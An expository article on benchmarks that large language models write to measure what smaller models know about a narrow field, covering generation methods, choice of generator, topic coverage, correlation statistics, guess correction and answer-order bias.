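# Benchmarks written by a stronger language model to test what smaller models know about a domain

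## What a generated benchmark is for

A generated benchmark is a set of questions and answers that one language model writes so that people can measure what other models know. The model that writes the questions is the *generator*, usually a large commercial system. The *tested models* are usually smaller ones that a laboratory or company can run on its own machines. People build these benchmarks mostly for narrow fields that have no good published test.

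A radiation biology laboratory might want a small model to help with its literature. In 2026 the candidates include Qwen3.5-9B, Olmo-3-7B, Apertus-8B and SmolLM3-3B. The number before the B is how many billions of parameters the model has, parameters being the numbers that training adjusts. *JudgeArena* (2026) compared these four models with four other open models, and Qwen3.5-9B came first on every test. But the tests measured general chat, not which model knows most about how a cell repairs its DNA after irradiation.

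In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) faced much the same problem at Argonne National Laboratory with eight older models of 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model, write multiple-choice questions from about 22,500 papers and abstracts on radiation and cancer biology, and kept 16,680 questions after filtering. The best small model, Llama-3-8B, answered 83.0% correctly, and the worst, TinyLlama, answered 17.6%, barely above the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven options.

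An *item* is a question with its options and recorded answer, and the recorded answers make up the *answer key*. GPT-4.1 wrote the key as well as the questions, so if it misread a paper, a tested model could lose a mark for a correct answer.

### What the existing measures miss

The laboratory could skip questions altogether. A language model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. A *base model* has learned only this; a *chat model* has had further training to follow instructions. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model of either kind predicts a given text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th token of a text of N tokens, then

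perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ).

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that a perplexity of k means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens. One run over a set of radiation biology papers would rank the candidates by perplexity and take almost no compute.

Perplexity, though, is computed from an average over every token, and most tokens in a scientific paper are ordinary English. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) object that perplexity therefore mixes knowledge of a field with general fluency. Suppose, for example, that one token in a twenty-token sentence is a technical term. A model that raises its probability for that term from 1% to 50% lowers the perplexity of the sentence by about 18%. A model that has learned nothing about the field, but makes each of the other nineteen tokens 1.25 times as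 probable, lowers it by about 19%.

Measurements support this, with some qualifications. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports correlations between perplexity and test accuracy that range from 0.77 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, to 0.20 on the yes/no questions of BoolQ (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The HellaSwag correlation is high partly because the test takes the ending to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, which is nearly a perplexity measurement. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), low perplexity did not predict factual accuracy in texts that models wrote on science topics, though perplexity on generated text differs somewhat from perplexity on a fixed set of papers. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so values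 for two model families may not be comparable.

Public benchmarks contain few questions in any one field. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, found 85 machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro and 21 in Humanity's Last Exam, two well-known broad tests. On 85 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about five points, so a six-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better. An overall ranking also may not hold on narrow topics. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, found that Google's Gemini Pro, among the strongest models on existing history tests, did worse than some 7-billion-parameter models on questions about Fordism and the Permian extinction. Their system searches for such surprises, so the finding shows that reversals happen but not how often.

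Public questions also leak into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment in which four public base models answered test questions and then kept generating. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 85% of the items in the science test OpenBookQA, answers included, and 35% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. None of this text was in its input. When recited items earned no credit, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. This penalty is harsh, since the model might have answered some of those items correctly anyway. Two of the other models lost 1.5 points or less, but a reader could not have told from the published scores alone which models would lose the most.

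A new exam written by experts would fix both problems, but producing one takes a lot of work. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) describes a bioengineering test for which 22 research groups produced 380 multiple-choice questions. Reviewers then audited 40 questions on which the models had done unusually well or badly and flagged 21 for revision or removal, so expert authorship doesn't guarantee a sound test. Smaller teams reuse existing questions. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) reports finding no benchmark for medical physics and uses 128 questions from a professional exam.

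Generating questions with a model saves the work of writing them, but most of the work of checking them remains. Islam and colleagues generated 1,854 questions in machine learning and finance for $515, about 28 cents each. Their experts then needed about 24 minutes to check one question. Checking them all at that rate would have taken about 740 hours, and they checked samples instead.

### Why a model can write a test that it might fail

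Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, base their method on "task asymmetry", meaning that writing a good question with a document at hand is easier than answering it from memory. In one example, a passage on the war between Britain and France in the 1750s mentions that French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg in 1757. The generator, Llama-3.3-70B, asked for the year and offered 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758. It could write this question without knowing any Canadian history, but a tested model needs that knowledge to answer because it never sees the passage.

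For this to work, the question must be *self-contained*, meaning that an expert could answer it without the passage, and *grounded*, meaning that the passage supports the question and its answer. The asymmetry helps with correctness and difficulty but not with importance, because a question can be drawn from trivia in a document as easily as from anything an expert would care about.

The practice is only a few years old. In late 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write tests of model behaviour, such as whether a model echoes its user's opinions. Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, applied the idea to knowledge. GPT-4 wrote ten questions in each of 1,000 subject areas from memory, then marked the replies. Experts who checked 100 of GPT-4's own answers found no mistakes, but the test was far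 too easy for chat models. ChatGPT earned full marks on 99.3% of the questions and the much smaller Vicuna-13B on 96.5%. A year later Li and colleagues' AutoBencher gave GPT-4 Wikipedia articles that the tested models could not see, and ChatGPT's accuracy was around 60%. The articles don't fully explain the lower score, because AutoBencher also steers towards topics on which models do badly. Most later systems also write questions from documents. YourBench, which Majurski and Matuszek name as one of the systems closest to their own work, rebuilds parts of the broad test MMLU from source texts. The Argonne team used research papers, and Islam and colleagues used textbooks.

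### Three uses, three degrees of trust

*Validity* is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so the same benchmark can be valid for one purpose but not for another.

To help someone choose a model, a benchmark only has to rank the models correctly. It can do this even with a fair number of wrong answers in its key, provided the errors affect all the models' scores about equally. The ranking becomes unreliable if the errors favour one family of models or if the gaps between scores are smaller than the noise. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (2025), a specialised model with 3 billion parameters scored 55.6% on 117 completion questions prepared with GPT-4o, and the runner-up, Phi-4-mini, scored 51.3%. That is 65 correct answers against 60, and each score has a standard error of more than four percentage points.

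A score of 83% means that a model knows 83% of radiation biology only if the items sample the field fairly, the key is correct, and the difficulty matches something outside the test. Gokdemir and colleagues also gave their eight models 335 questions from a professional study guide. Llama-3-8B came first on both tests, but scored 66.5% on the study guide questions and 83.0% on the generated items. A laboratory could have used either test to choose the same model, but could not safely have promised its clinicians 83% accuracy.

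The most demanding use is as a *reference benchmark*, the standard by which people judge some other measure of knowledge, because a flaw in it spoils the evaluation of every metric checked against it, not just one ranking of models. Sharma and colleagues used a generated benchmark this way to test a metric that takes little compute and is based on prediction rank, the position of the correct next token in a model's list of candidates. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write sentences to complete, checked these against human-written items in one of their four fields, and then treated Claude's items as the standard. Their metric agreed well with this standard, but perplexity did not when they tested chat models. Some of their metric's agreement could come from shared design, since Claude worked from keywords that their pipeline supplied and both tests use sentence completion.

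### Knowledge, reading and test-taking

Psychologists developed the idea of *construct validity* for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies the same reasoning to language models, since users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics test. Researchers are not very careful about this difference. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Language models had written at least some of the items in 31.2%. Reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate,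 but the overall pattern would hold even with a fair amount of error.

A benchmark meant to test domain knowledge can end up testing reading comprehension instead. A model given the Louisbourg passage along with the question only has to read. The Argonne results show how much the two abilities can differ. Answering from memory, SmolLM3-3B scored 47.1% and OLMo-7B 38.0%. When the researchers supplied relevant passages from the papers, SmolLM3 rose to 80.3% and OLMo only to 44.3%, which widened the gap between them from nine points to 36. Questions that reveal much of their source text will move the gap towards the larger figure.

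Test-taking skill distorts scores in both directions. TinyLlama got 8.9% on the professional questions, which is worse than random guessing if each question has eleven or fewer options. Ignorance alone does not produce a score that low, so the model probably failed to give its answers in the format the grader expected. Test-taking skill can also inflate scores. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Chandak and colleagues showing that models can often answer popular multiple-choice tests from the options alone. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such side skills separately and adjusting scores for them.

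The effect of model size is harder to remove. Kearns found that when researchers use standard statistical methods to extract a common ability from many benchmark scores, that ability is largely a proxy for the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters may beat one with 1 billion on radiation biology for reasons that would also make it win on contract law. So a convincing domain test should produce results that agree with those of other tests in its field and, at least sometimes, differ from those of tests in unrelated fields.

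### Two ways for tests to agree

Much of the evidence for generated benchmarks consists of a correlation: the same models take the generated test and a human-written one, and somebody compares the two columns of scores. *Pearson correlation* asks how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x and y as the two scores of each model, and x̄ and ȳ as the averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²).

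*Spearman correlation* replaces each score with the model's rank and applies the same formula. Both correlations range from −1 to 1. The invented scores below, in per cent, show that the two can give completely different results.

| Model | Generated test | Human exam 1 | Human exam 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 62 | 32 |
| C | 61 | 61 | 35 |
| D | 62 | 60 | 75 |
| Pearson with generated test | | 0.997 | 0.44 |
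| Spearman with generated test | | 0.20 | 1.00 |

On exam 1, the Pearson correlation is almost perfect, almost entirely because model A does very badly on both tests. The two tests rank the three usable models in opposite orders. Only one point separates each of these models from the next, so the reversal may be noise, and neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation can show whether it is. On exam 2, the generated test ranks the models in the same order as the exam, but it doesn't show that D is far better than the others.

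Majurski and Matuszek describe the Pearson figure as a check on absolute performance, but it is a weaker check than that suggests, because adding 20 points to every score on one of the tests would not change it. Spearman correlation is more relevant to choosing a model, but it needs a fair number of models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a worthless test would produce a perfect Spearman correlation about once in 24 tries.

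## Writing the questions: source material, generator and prompt

A generator can write questions from memory, from a list of keywords, or from documents in its prompt. This choice largely determines which parts of a field the benchmark covers, how often the answer key is wrong, and how recent the facts are.

### Memory, keywords or documents

Having the generator write questions without source material takes the least preparation. GPT-4 worked this way in the 2023 test on which ChatGPT earned almost full marks. Li and colleagues point out that a generator without sources may invent answers and cannot write questions harder than those it can answer. In their early trials, GPT-4 also tended to propose well-known topics, which made the questions too easy. Without sources, a generator also has no information about events after its training data ended.

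When the prompt includes a list of keywords, the generator no longer chooses the topics. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extracted topics and typical terms from four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. These lists, with snippets of example questions, were given to between six and eight models, which wrote 16,669 items. The Claude-written benchmark of Sharma and colleagues also started from keywords. An organisation can use such a list to get a test on private material without showing the generator any private documents. But the facts still come from the generator's memory, and the questions tend to be easy. On the English computer science items, the tested models averaged between 85% and 91% correct, depending on which model had written the questions.

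With documents, the answers come from a text that people can check. Human checkers have looked for faulty items in benchmarks of all three kinds:

| Starting point | What decides the coverage | Faults found | Newest possible facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Topics that the generator thinks of | 0 of 100 answers (Bai and colleagues) | End of the generator's training data |
| Keywords | The list | 5 of 146 items (Zheng and colleagues) | End of the generator's training data |
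| Documents | The choice of documents | 3 of 100 items (Islam and colleagues); 9 of 120 items (Majurski and Matuszek) | Date of the documents |

These counts don't show that documents make an answer key more accurate. Different people checked the items by different standards, and GPT-4 is unlikely to be wrong about something that nearly every model knows. Documents probably help mainly by letting the generator ask harder questions without making many more mistakes.

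Documents also allow fresher questions. *YourBench* (2025) describes a collection of 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, so models trained earlier could not have memorised them. This advantage doesn't last, since models released in 2026 may well have trained on the same pages. New documents also change what a test measures. When Majurski and Matuszek wrote questions from two documents newer than the tested models' training data, the models had to work out likely answers from related knowledge. A laboratory that wants to know what a model has learned about radiation biology should therefore use mostly documents whose content the model had a chance to learn.

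### Information that the tested model does not see

Li and colleagues designed AutoBencher to give the question generator source articles that the tested model never sees. Their generator was the January 2024 version of GPT-4. It first proposes a topic, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and the program keeps the topic only if the matching Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The program then retrieves relevant articles and adds them to GPT-4's prompt, and GPT-4 writes questions and answers from them. Each question must be self-contained and grounded in the articles.

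Li and colleagues call the articles "privileged information" and use other kinds where articles would not help. For mathematics, GPT-4 writes Python code along with each question, and the code's output becomes the answer. For tests in other languages, GPT-4 writes the question in English and a second model translates it. Paid online workers found errors in 5% of AutoBencher's items overall. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science.

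AutoBencher also searches for topics that models find hard. After each round, GPT-4 sees how well one tested model did on every topic so far and proposes five new ones. After eight rounds the program chooses the topic with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance between the models' accuracies and their mean. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from their scores on older tests.

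The search has a large effect on error rates. In history, the best model got 10% of human-written questions wrong. It got 26% wrong when GPT-4 proposed topics without feedback, and 44% with feedback. The 26% reflects both the articles and the formula, which the program still used to choose among the proposed topics. Because the formula favours topics with unusual results, AutoBencher is good at finding gaps in what models know but poor at estimating how much of a field a model knows.

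### From a document to a list of questions

Majurski and Matuszek want to cover a document evenly, so they use a four-step procedure to write questions on every topic the generator finds in it.

1. A program converts the document to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings. They use the tool Docling for PDF files and pandoc for web pages.
2. The program cuts the text into its sections. Current models could read the whole document at once, but cutting it spreads the questions over all its parts.
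3. The generator reads one section and lists topics that would make difficult questions for an expert.
4. For each topic, the generator reads the section again and writes one question, the correct answer and a justification of the answer.

The tested models never see the justification. Its only purpose is to make the generator less likely to record a wrong answer.

The number of questions depends on how many topics the generator finds. A 2021 review of robotic prosthetic hands had roughly 30 sections, with an average of 7.7 topics each, and yielded 210 questions. Runs with GPT-4.1 (April 2025), the most expensive generator used, cost $16 on average, and testing models took about half the computing.

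The procedure uses only the text, so it misses anything that appears only in a table, chart or image. It also relies on the document being sensibly divided by its author, and it doesn't give more weight to important sections. Majurski and Matuszek tried to remove duplicate topics by grouping similar ones, but found no satisfying improvement. The remaining duplicates came from different sections, so they led to different questions anyway.

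They later applied the method to six open textbooks, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) as the generator and blocks of 4,000 tokens instead of sections. Of the 120 questions they checked by hand, 111 were well formed and had a correct answer, but the text fully supported only 104. In many of the unsupported questions, the generator had added correct information that was not in the book.

One item asked about the film that protects stainless steel, and the generator answered "chromium oxide". The film does consist mainly of chromium oxide, but the reviewers marked the answer wrong, partly because the book mentions only "an oxide layer". A true answer that isn't grounded in the book does little harm in itself to a test of knowledge, but a checker who has only the book can't tell it from an invented one.

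### Summaries, quotations and several generators

*YourBench* gives the generator more context by supplying a model-written summary of the whole document with each chunk of text. The summary can, for example, identify the treatment that a table of survival rates refers to. Some prompts include several chunks, so that answering a question requires facts from more than one of them. The generator also sets the number of questions according to how many the material can support.

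The generator must quote the exact passage that supports each answer, so a program can check the quotation against the source. The justification that Majurski and Matuszek's generator gives is harder to check because the generator writes it in its own words.

YourBench also uses several generators on the same text and pools their questions, so that the habits of any one model matter less. If several questions are nearly identical, the program keeps one and gives it extra weight in the final score. The extra weight is meant to reflect the importance of a point that attracts many questions, although that point may simply be the most obvious thing to ask about.

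Generators differ in how valid and varied their questions are. Twenty annotators judged whether 2,000 questions were clear, sensible and answerable from the source, and on average about 85% passed. OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025) reached 96%, but its questions covered a narrow range and were often routine. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B (September 2024) wrote some of the most varied questions, though somewhat fewer were valid, and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) did well on both counts. Pooling therefore adds variety but also brings in more faulty questions than o3-mini would have written alone, so a pooled benchmark depends more on later checks. The computing is cheap either way. Recreating one subject of MMLU from a few Wikipedia pages took less than five minutes and cost less than $2.

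### AstroMLab 1 and the wording of the prompt

Ting, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *AstroMLab 1*, generated questions from whole articles rather than excerpts. They collected 885 articles, published between 1963 and 2023, from the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, which invites leading researchers to summarise a subfield in about 40 pages. They converted the pages to text with a program called Nougat, then gave each article to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) and asked for five multiple-choice questions, for a total of 4,425. Gemini could take in a million tokens at once, more than any other model when the work began, though it was not the best model at astronomy.

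Gemini had to supply four options for each question, an explanation and the paragraphs that supported the answer. The prompt also contained three instructions that the team considered important:

- The question should be specific to the article, but general enough to make sense on its own.
- The answer should be general too, and should not point to a section of the article.
- All four options should be about equally long.

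The team added the rule about length because Gemini tended to make the correct option the longest. Without the rule, a tested model could have scored well by choosing the longest option.

Five questions are a small sample of about 15,000 words, and Gemini chose what to ask about. Ting and colleagues report that most of the questions concern key knowledge in the field, which is plausible for review articles. Because each article contributes the same number of questions, a review from 1970 counts as much as one from 2020. The team accepts that some answers from older reviews may be out of date, and a model that has learned the current view could lose marks on these questions. Experts judged the quality of a sample of the questions adequate, but that is weaker evidence than a count of errors.

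Islam and colleagues changed the order of generation so that the model works out the solution before it writes the question. When they simply asked Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) for a question about a textbook chapter, the result often had only a superficial connection to the chapter. So Gemini first lists the chapter's concepts and how they depend on one another, then works out a chain of solution steps, and finally writes a question whose solution follows that chain. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), checks the steps, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

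The method produced few errors, but it changed what the benchmark measures. The models scored similarly on easy and medium questions, so Islam and colleagues kept only hard ones that ask the model to apply, analyse, evaluate or create something. A small model could remember most of the facts in a textbook and still fail many of these. A benchmark meant mainly to test what a small model remembers should keep some of the easier questions.

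### Choosing the generator

The obvious choice is the most capable model available, but the evidence for it is mixed. Majurski and Matuszek tried 13 generators and compared each generated test with human-written questions about the same passages. These are some of their results for multiple-choice questions:

| Generator | Released | Pearson with human test | Spearman with human test |
|---|---|---|---|
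| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 0.28 | 0.75 |

GPT-4.1 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama's questions produced a ranking of the tested models closer to the human test's. The reason seems to be how the generators write. The prompt required each question to include whatever a reader needs to understand it, and GPT-4.1-mini included so much detail that every model scored close to 100%. GPT-4.1's questions were clear and correct but less varied than most. Phi-4 also wrote very long questions and often added invented material unrelated to the passage. OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) tended to add facts from its own knowledge.

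The order of the generators is less certain than it looks in the table. With 13 tested models, a Spearman correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 0.94, which includes Maverick's 0.92. The gap between the Pearson correlations of 0.82 and 0.28 is more convincing, because they use more data, with a separate score from each model for each set of passages. Maverick had rewritten the human questions to make sense without the passages, which may have given it an advantage, but the results changed very little when other models did the rewriting.

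*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) reports results that seem to favour strong generators. It covers tests for conversational agents, systems that handle customer requests according to a company's rules. Five models wrote tasks for an airline and a retailer: GPT-5.4 (March 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama 3.2 1B (September 2024). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with Gemini 2 Flash, which wrote none of the tasks, then judged whether the tasks were consistent with the rules and how many of the rules the tasks tested. For the airline, the two strongest generators ranked above the two middle ones on every measure, and the middle ones ranked above the smallest. For the retailer, 92% of the comparisons followed this order.

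However, Koren and colleagues assumed from the start that stronger models write better tests, because they wanted to find out whether their measures could detect the difference. Their result fits this assumption but can't prove it. For independent evidence, they had one person rate 50 tasks, and the ratings correlated with the judges' scores at 0.32 to 0.67. The measures may also reflect more than quality. τ³-bench, a test written by people, scored about as low as the tests from the two smallest Llama models, probably in part because it describes the expected behaviour in less detail.

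The two sets of results are compatible if a generator needs a minimum level of ability and its writing habits matter more above it. Very small models did badly in both studies. In Majurski and Matuszek's comparison, Llama 3.2 3B had a Spearman correlation of only 0.25. Koren and colleagues compared models ranging from one billion parameters to frontier models, and over such a wide range, ability should matter more than writing habits.

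Zheng and colleagues measured question-writing skill differently, using each item's *discrimination*, the correlation between answering that item correctly and doing well on the rest of the test. GPT-5-mini (August 2025) had the highest average discrimination, 0.30, and the checks rejected only 3.5% of its items. Qwen3-Next-80B (September 2025) came last of the six generators, with an average discrimination of 0.19 and 14.1% of its items rejected, but it had the highest discrimination on the Chinese computer science questions. Across models, skill at answering and skill at writing had a Spearman correlation of about 0.37, but this figure is very imprecise because at most eight models did both. The generators' ranking changed between subjects, which is a good reason to test a generator in the field where it will be used.

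Few comparisons yet involve the frontier models of 2026. *AutoSciBench* (2026) describes benchmarks that two of these models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote for scientific agents. Both models also judged the benchmarks, and both rated Opus's as more useful in computational biology and materials science. However, a judge's rating of usefulness is weak evidence of whether a benchmark ranks models correctly.

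*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus wrote the main benchmark (Alibaba has used that name for a series of models, so it doesn't give a date). Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of autumn 2026, then wrote 300 new questions from 100 of the same source texts, using the same prompt template. GPT-6-sol scored 89.0% on Qwen's questions and 84.3% on Claude's, GPT-5 scored 76.0% and 79.0%, and GPT-4.1 scored 77.3% on both. None of the differences between the two sets of questions was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 swapped ranks, but the gaps between them were also well within the noise. A much newer generator therefore made no clear difference when the texts and prompt stayed the same, although a test of 300 questions could easily miss a difference of five points.

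A team with a limited budget would probably gain more from good documents and a careful prompt than from the newest generator. Majurski and Matuszek recommend testing generators on passages that already have human-written questions. Such a test would have quickly shown that GPT-4.1-mini's questions were too easy, since almost every model answered almost all of them correctly.

### How the documents define the domain

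Whoever chooses the source documents also decides what "the domain" means. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions on DNA repair and 60% on radiation dosimetry correctly, while model B answers 65% and 75%. If 70% of the questions concern DNA repair and the rest dosimetry, A scores higher, by 74% to 68%. If 70% concern dosimetry, B scores higher, by 72% to 66%. Both results are correct for their mix of questions, but a laboratory that works mainly on dosimetry could choose the wrong model if most of the papers it collected are about DNA repair.

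The balance of topics can be very uneven. *TESTAGENT* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combines keywords with documents. A user names the topics, a search program finds relevant passages in the user's documents, and DeepSeek V3 writes questions from them. The paper's medical collection could support 19,742 questions, 19,392 about diseases and 350 about hospital departments, because it holds 24 pieces of information on each of 808 diseases and only seven on each of 50 departments. A benchmark that used all of these questions would be 98% about diseases. Users can correct this through the topics they name, but only if they know about the imbalance.

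Islam and colleagues let an expert choose the textbooks and treated the chapters as a map of the field. They measured coverage by *normalised entropy*. If a share pₖ of the questions falls on topic k, and there are N topics, then

coverage = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log N.

The score is 1 if every topic has the same number of questions, and 0 if one topic has them all. The machine learning benchmark written by Gemini scored 0.98, against 0.81 for the machine learning questions in MMLU-Pro and 0.68 for those in Humanity's Last Exam. But Gemini wrote its questions chapter by chapter, so a score close to 1 was almost guaranteed. Small tests also can't score very high. The 21 questions from Humanity's Last Exam could reach at most 0.77 across 53 topics. The topics come from the books, so "personal finance" here means the contents of one textbook from 2012. Equal coverage of chapters is a reasonable default,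 but employers need some chapters more than others.

A large benchmark can still leave parts of its field untested. In *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue against the habit of simply collecting as much text and as many questions as possible. They propose that a benchmark should cover the whole field with as little repetition as possible, and call this approach Comp-Comp, for comprehensiveness and compactness.

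Repetition also makes a benchmark less precise than its size suggests. If 1,000 questions come in groups of ten, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.8 because the questions test nearly the same thing, the benchmark is only about as precise as one with 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 122 independent questions. The repeated subject also gets more weight in the average.

Comp-Comp looks for gaps in a benchmark with the help of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. These numbers work like coordinates on a map. At each point d, the program estimates how densely the source texts cluster around it, f_C(d), and how densely the existing questions do, f_Q(d). It then calculates

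gap(d) = log( f_C(d) / f_Q(d) ).

A high value means that the sources cover a subject extensively but there are few questions about it. The program then generates more questions on that subject and recalculates the value. Similarly, it adds a new batch of text to the sources only if the batch overlaps little with the text already there.

Chen and colleagues used the method to build PolyBench, a benchmark about a university. Fixed templates produced the questions about staff and courses, and Llama 3 8B (April 2024) wrote those based on departments' documents. The finished benchmark has 24,883 questions, only 1.7% of the number that could have been produced from the material. This reduction shows how much repetition the method can remove, but not whether the smaller set ranks models as well as the full set would.

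PolyBench also shows that covering a collection evenly is different from covering what matters. About 56% of its questions are about staff, which suits an assistant that helps people find the right professor but is an odd emphasis for a test of academic knowledge. Chen and colleagues partly correct for this by adding questions that people had asked, taken from lists of frequently asked questions and online forums, which make up about 11% of the benchmark. A radiation biology laboratory could do something similar by collecting the questions its staff already ask colleagues or chatbots, then choosing papers on each topic in proportion to the number of questions about it.

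## Choosing a question format and a score

A generator can turn the same fact into three kinds of test item. It can write a multiple-choice question about the year French ships defended Louisbourg, with four dates as options. It can also write the same question without options, or an unfinished sentence for the tested model to continue, such as "French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg in the year". Multiple choice is the easiest to grade, since a program only has to compare letters. Open questions are closest to how people use a chat model, but another model has to grade the answers. Sentence completion needs neither options nor a judge, and it suits base models.

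The question format can determine which model ranks first. When Majurski and Matuszek generated tests from two academic papers, the Gemma 3 models ranked in the middle on multiple-choice questions. On open questions about the same papers, the versions with 12 and 27 billion parameters beat every other model.

### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among n options on the rest. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/n, and solving for k gives

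k = (s − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

On the Argonne radiation biology test, which had seven options per question, correcting for random guessing lowers Llama-3-8B's score from 83.0% to 80.2% and TinyLlama's from 17.6% to 3.9%. For a given score, the correction is larger when there are fewer options. A score of 60% becomes 55.6% with ten options and 46.7% with four.

Negative marking in school exams does the same thing. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) points, and a blank scores zero, so random guessing gains nothing on average. If nobody leaves a blank, the average mark is k. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied negative marking to 31 models, which could also decline to answer, and the ranking stayed close to the one from plain accuracy. This is unsurprising, because if every model answers every question and all the questions have the same number of options, the correction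 only rescales the scores and can't change their order.

A laboratory that only wants a ranking can therefore usually skip the correction. The correction matters when questions with different numbers of options go into one average, which is why *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, uses the formula. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, has a similar problem because random guessing earns 25% on its single-choice questions but 50% on those that consist of four true-or-false judgements.

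The formula doesn't remove all the luck, because a model with partial knowledge guesses better than at random. If it can rule out two of four options, it gets half of its guesses right. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes reducing this advantage by combining the options from five four-option questions into one shared list of 20. A random guess then succeeds 5% of the time, and ruling out a few weak options no longer helps much. This works only if no option written for one question is also a correct answer to another, which would be hard to guarantee in a field like DNA repair, where the same few proteins could appear as options in many questions.

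### The order of the options

*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 switched its answer from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when only the order of the options changed.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the order of the options and the wording of the instructions matter on 200 computer science questions from MMLU, half college level and half high-school level. They shuffled the options three times, then moved every correct answer to A, then to B, C and D. They also tried six wordings of the instructions, from "Pick A, B, C, or D" to a long passage telling the model it was an expert. Both kinds of change altered the ranking of the chat models. Llama-2 7B Chat and OLMo 2 7B Instruct were especially sensitive to the order of the options, and longer instructions generally lowered accuracy.

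Some of this reshuffling is to be expected in a small test. With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so two similar models can swap ranks after a harmless change. Chance is less likely to explain the large shifts that appear when every correct answer has the same letter.

Base models usually see a few solved examples before the real question, and these can also influence the answer. When Sharma and colleagues gave all five examples the same correct letter, the scores of smaller models changed considerably. They illustrate the problem with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. Asked only for the capital of France, with Paris as option C, it answered C. After three solved examples about Germany, Italy and Spain, it chose Madrid. But Paris had also moved from C to D, so either change could explain the different answer, and a model guessing at random would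 have got the first version right one time in four.

Larger experiments confirm that the order of the answer options matters, most of all for small models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to every MMLU question through all four positions. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B varied by 15.3 points depending on the position, and by 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples. The figures for GPT-5.2 were 3.6 and 2.2 points. When the prompt told Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step, without examples, its accuracy varied by only 5.1 points. Letting models reason before they answer is therefore an easy precaution.

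Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 points depending on which letter marked the correct answer. For 15.4% of pairs of models, the order of the options decided which one scored higher. Park and Lee took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer and allowed no reasoning, which probably made the effect larger.

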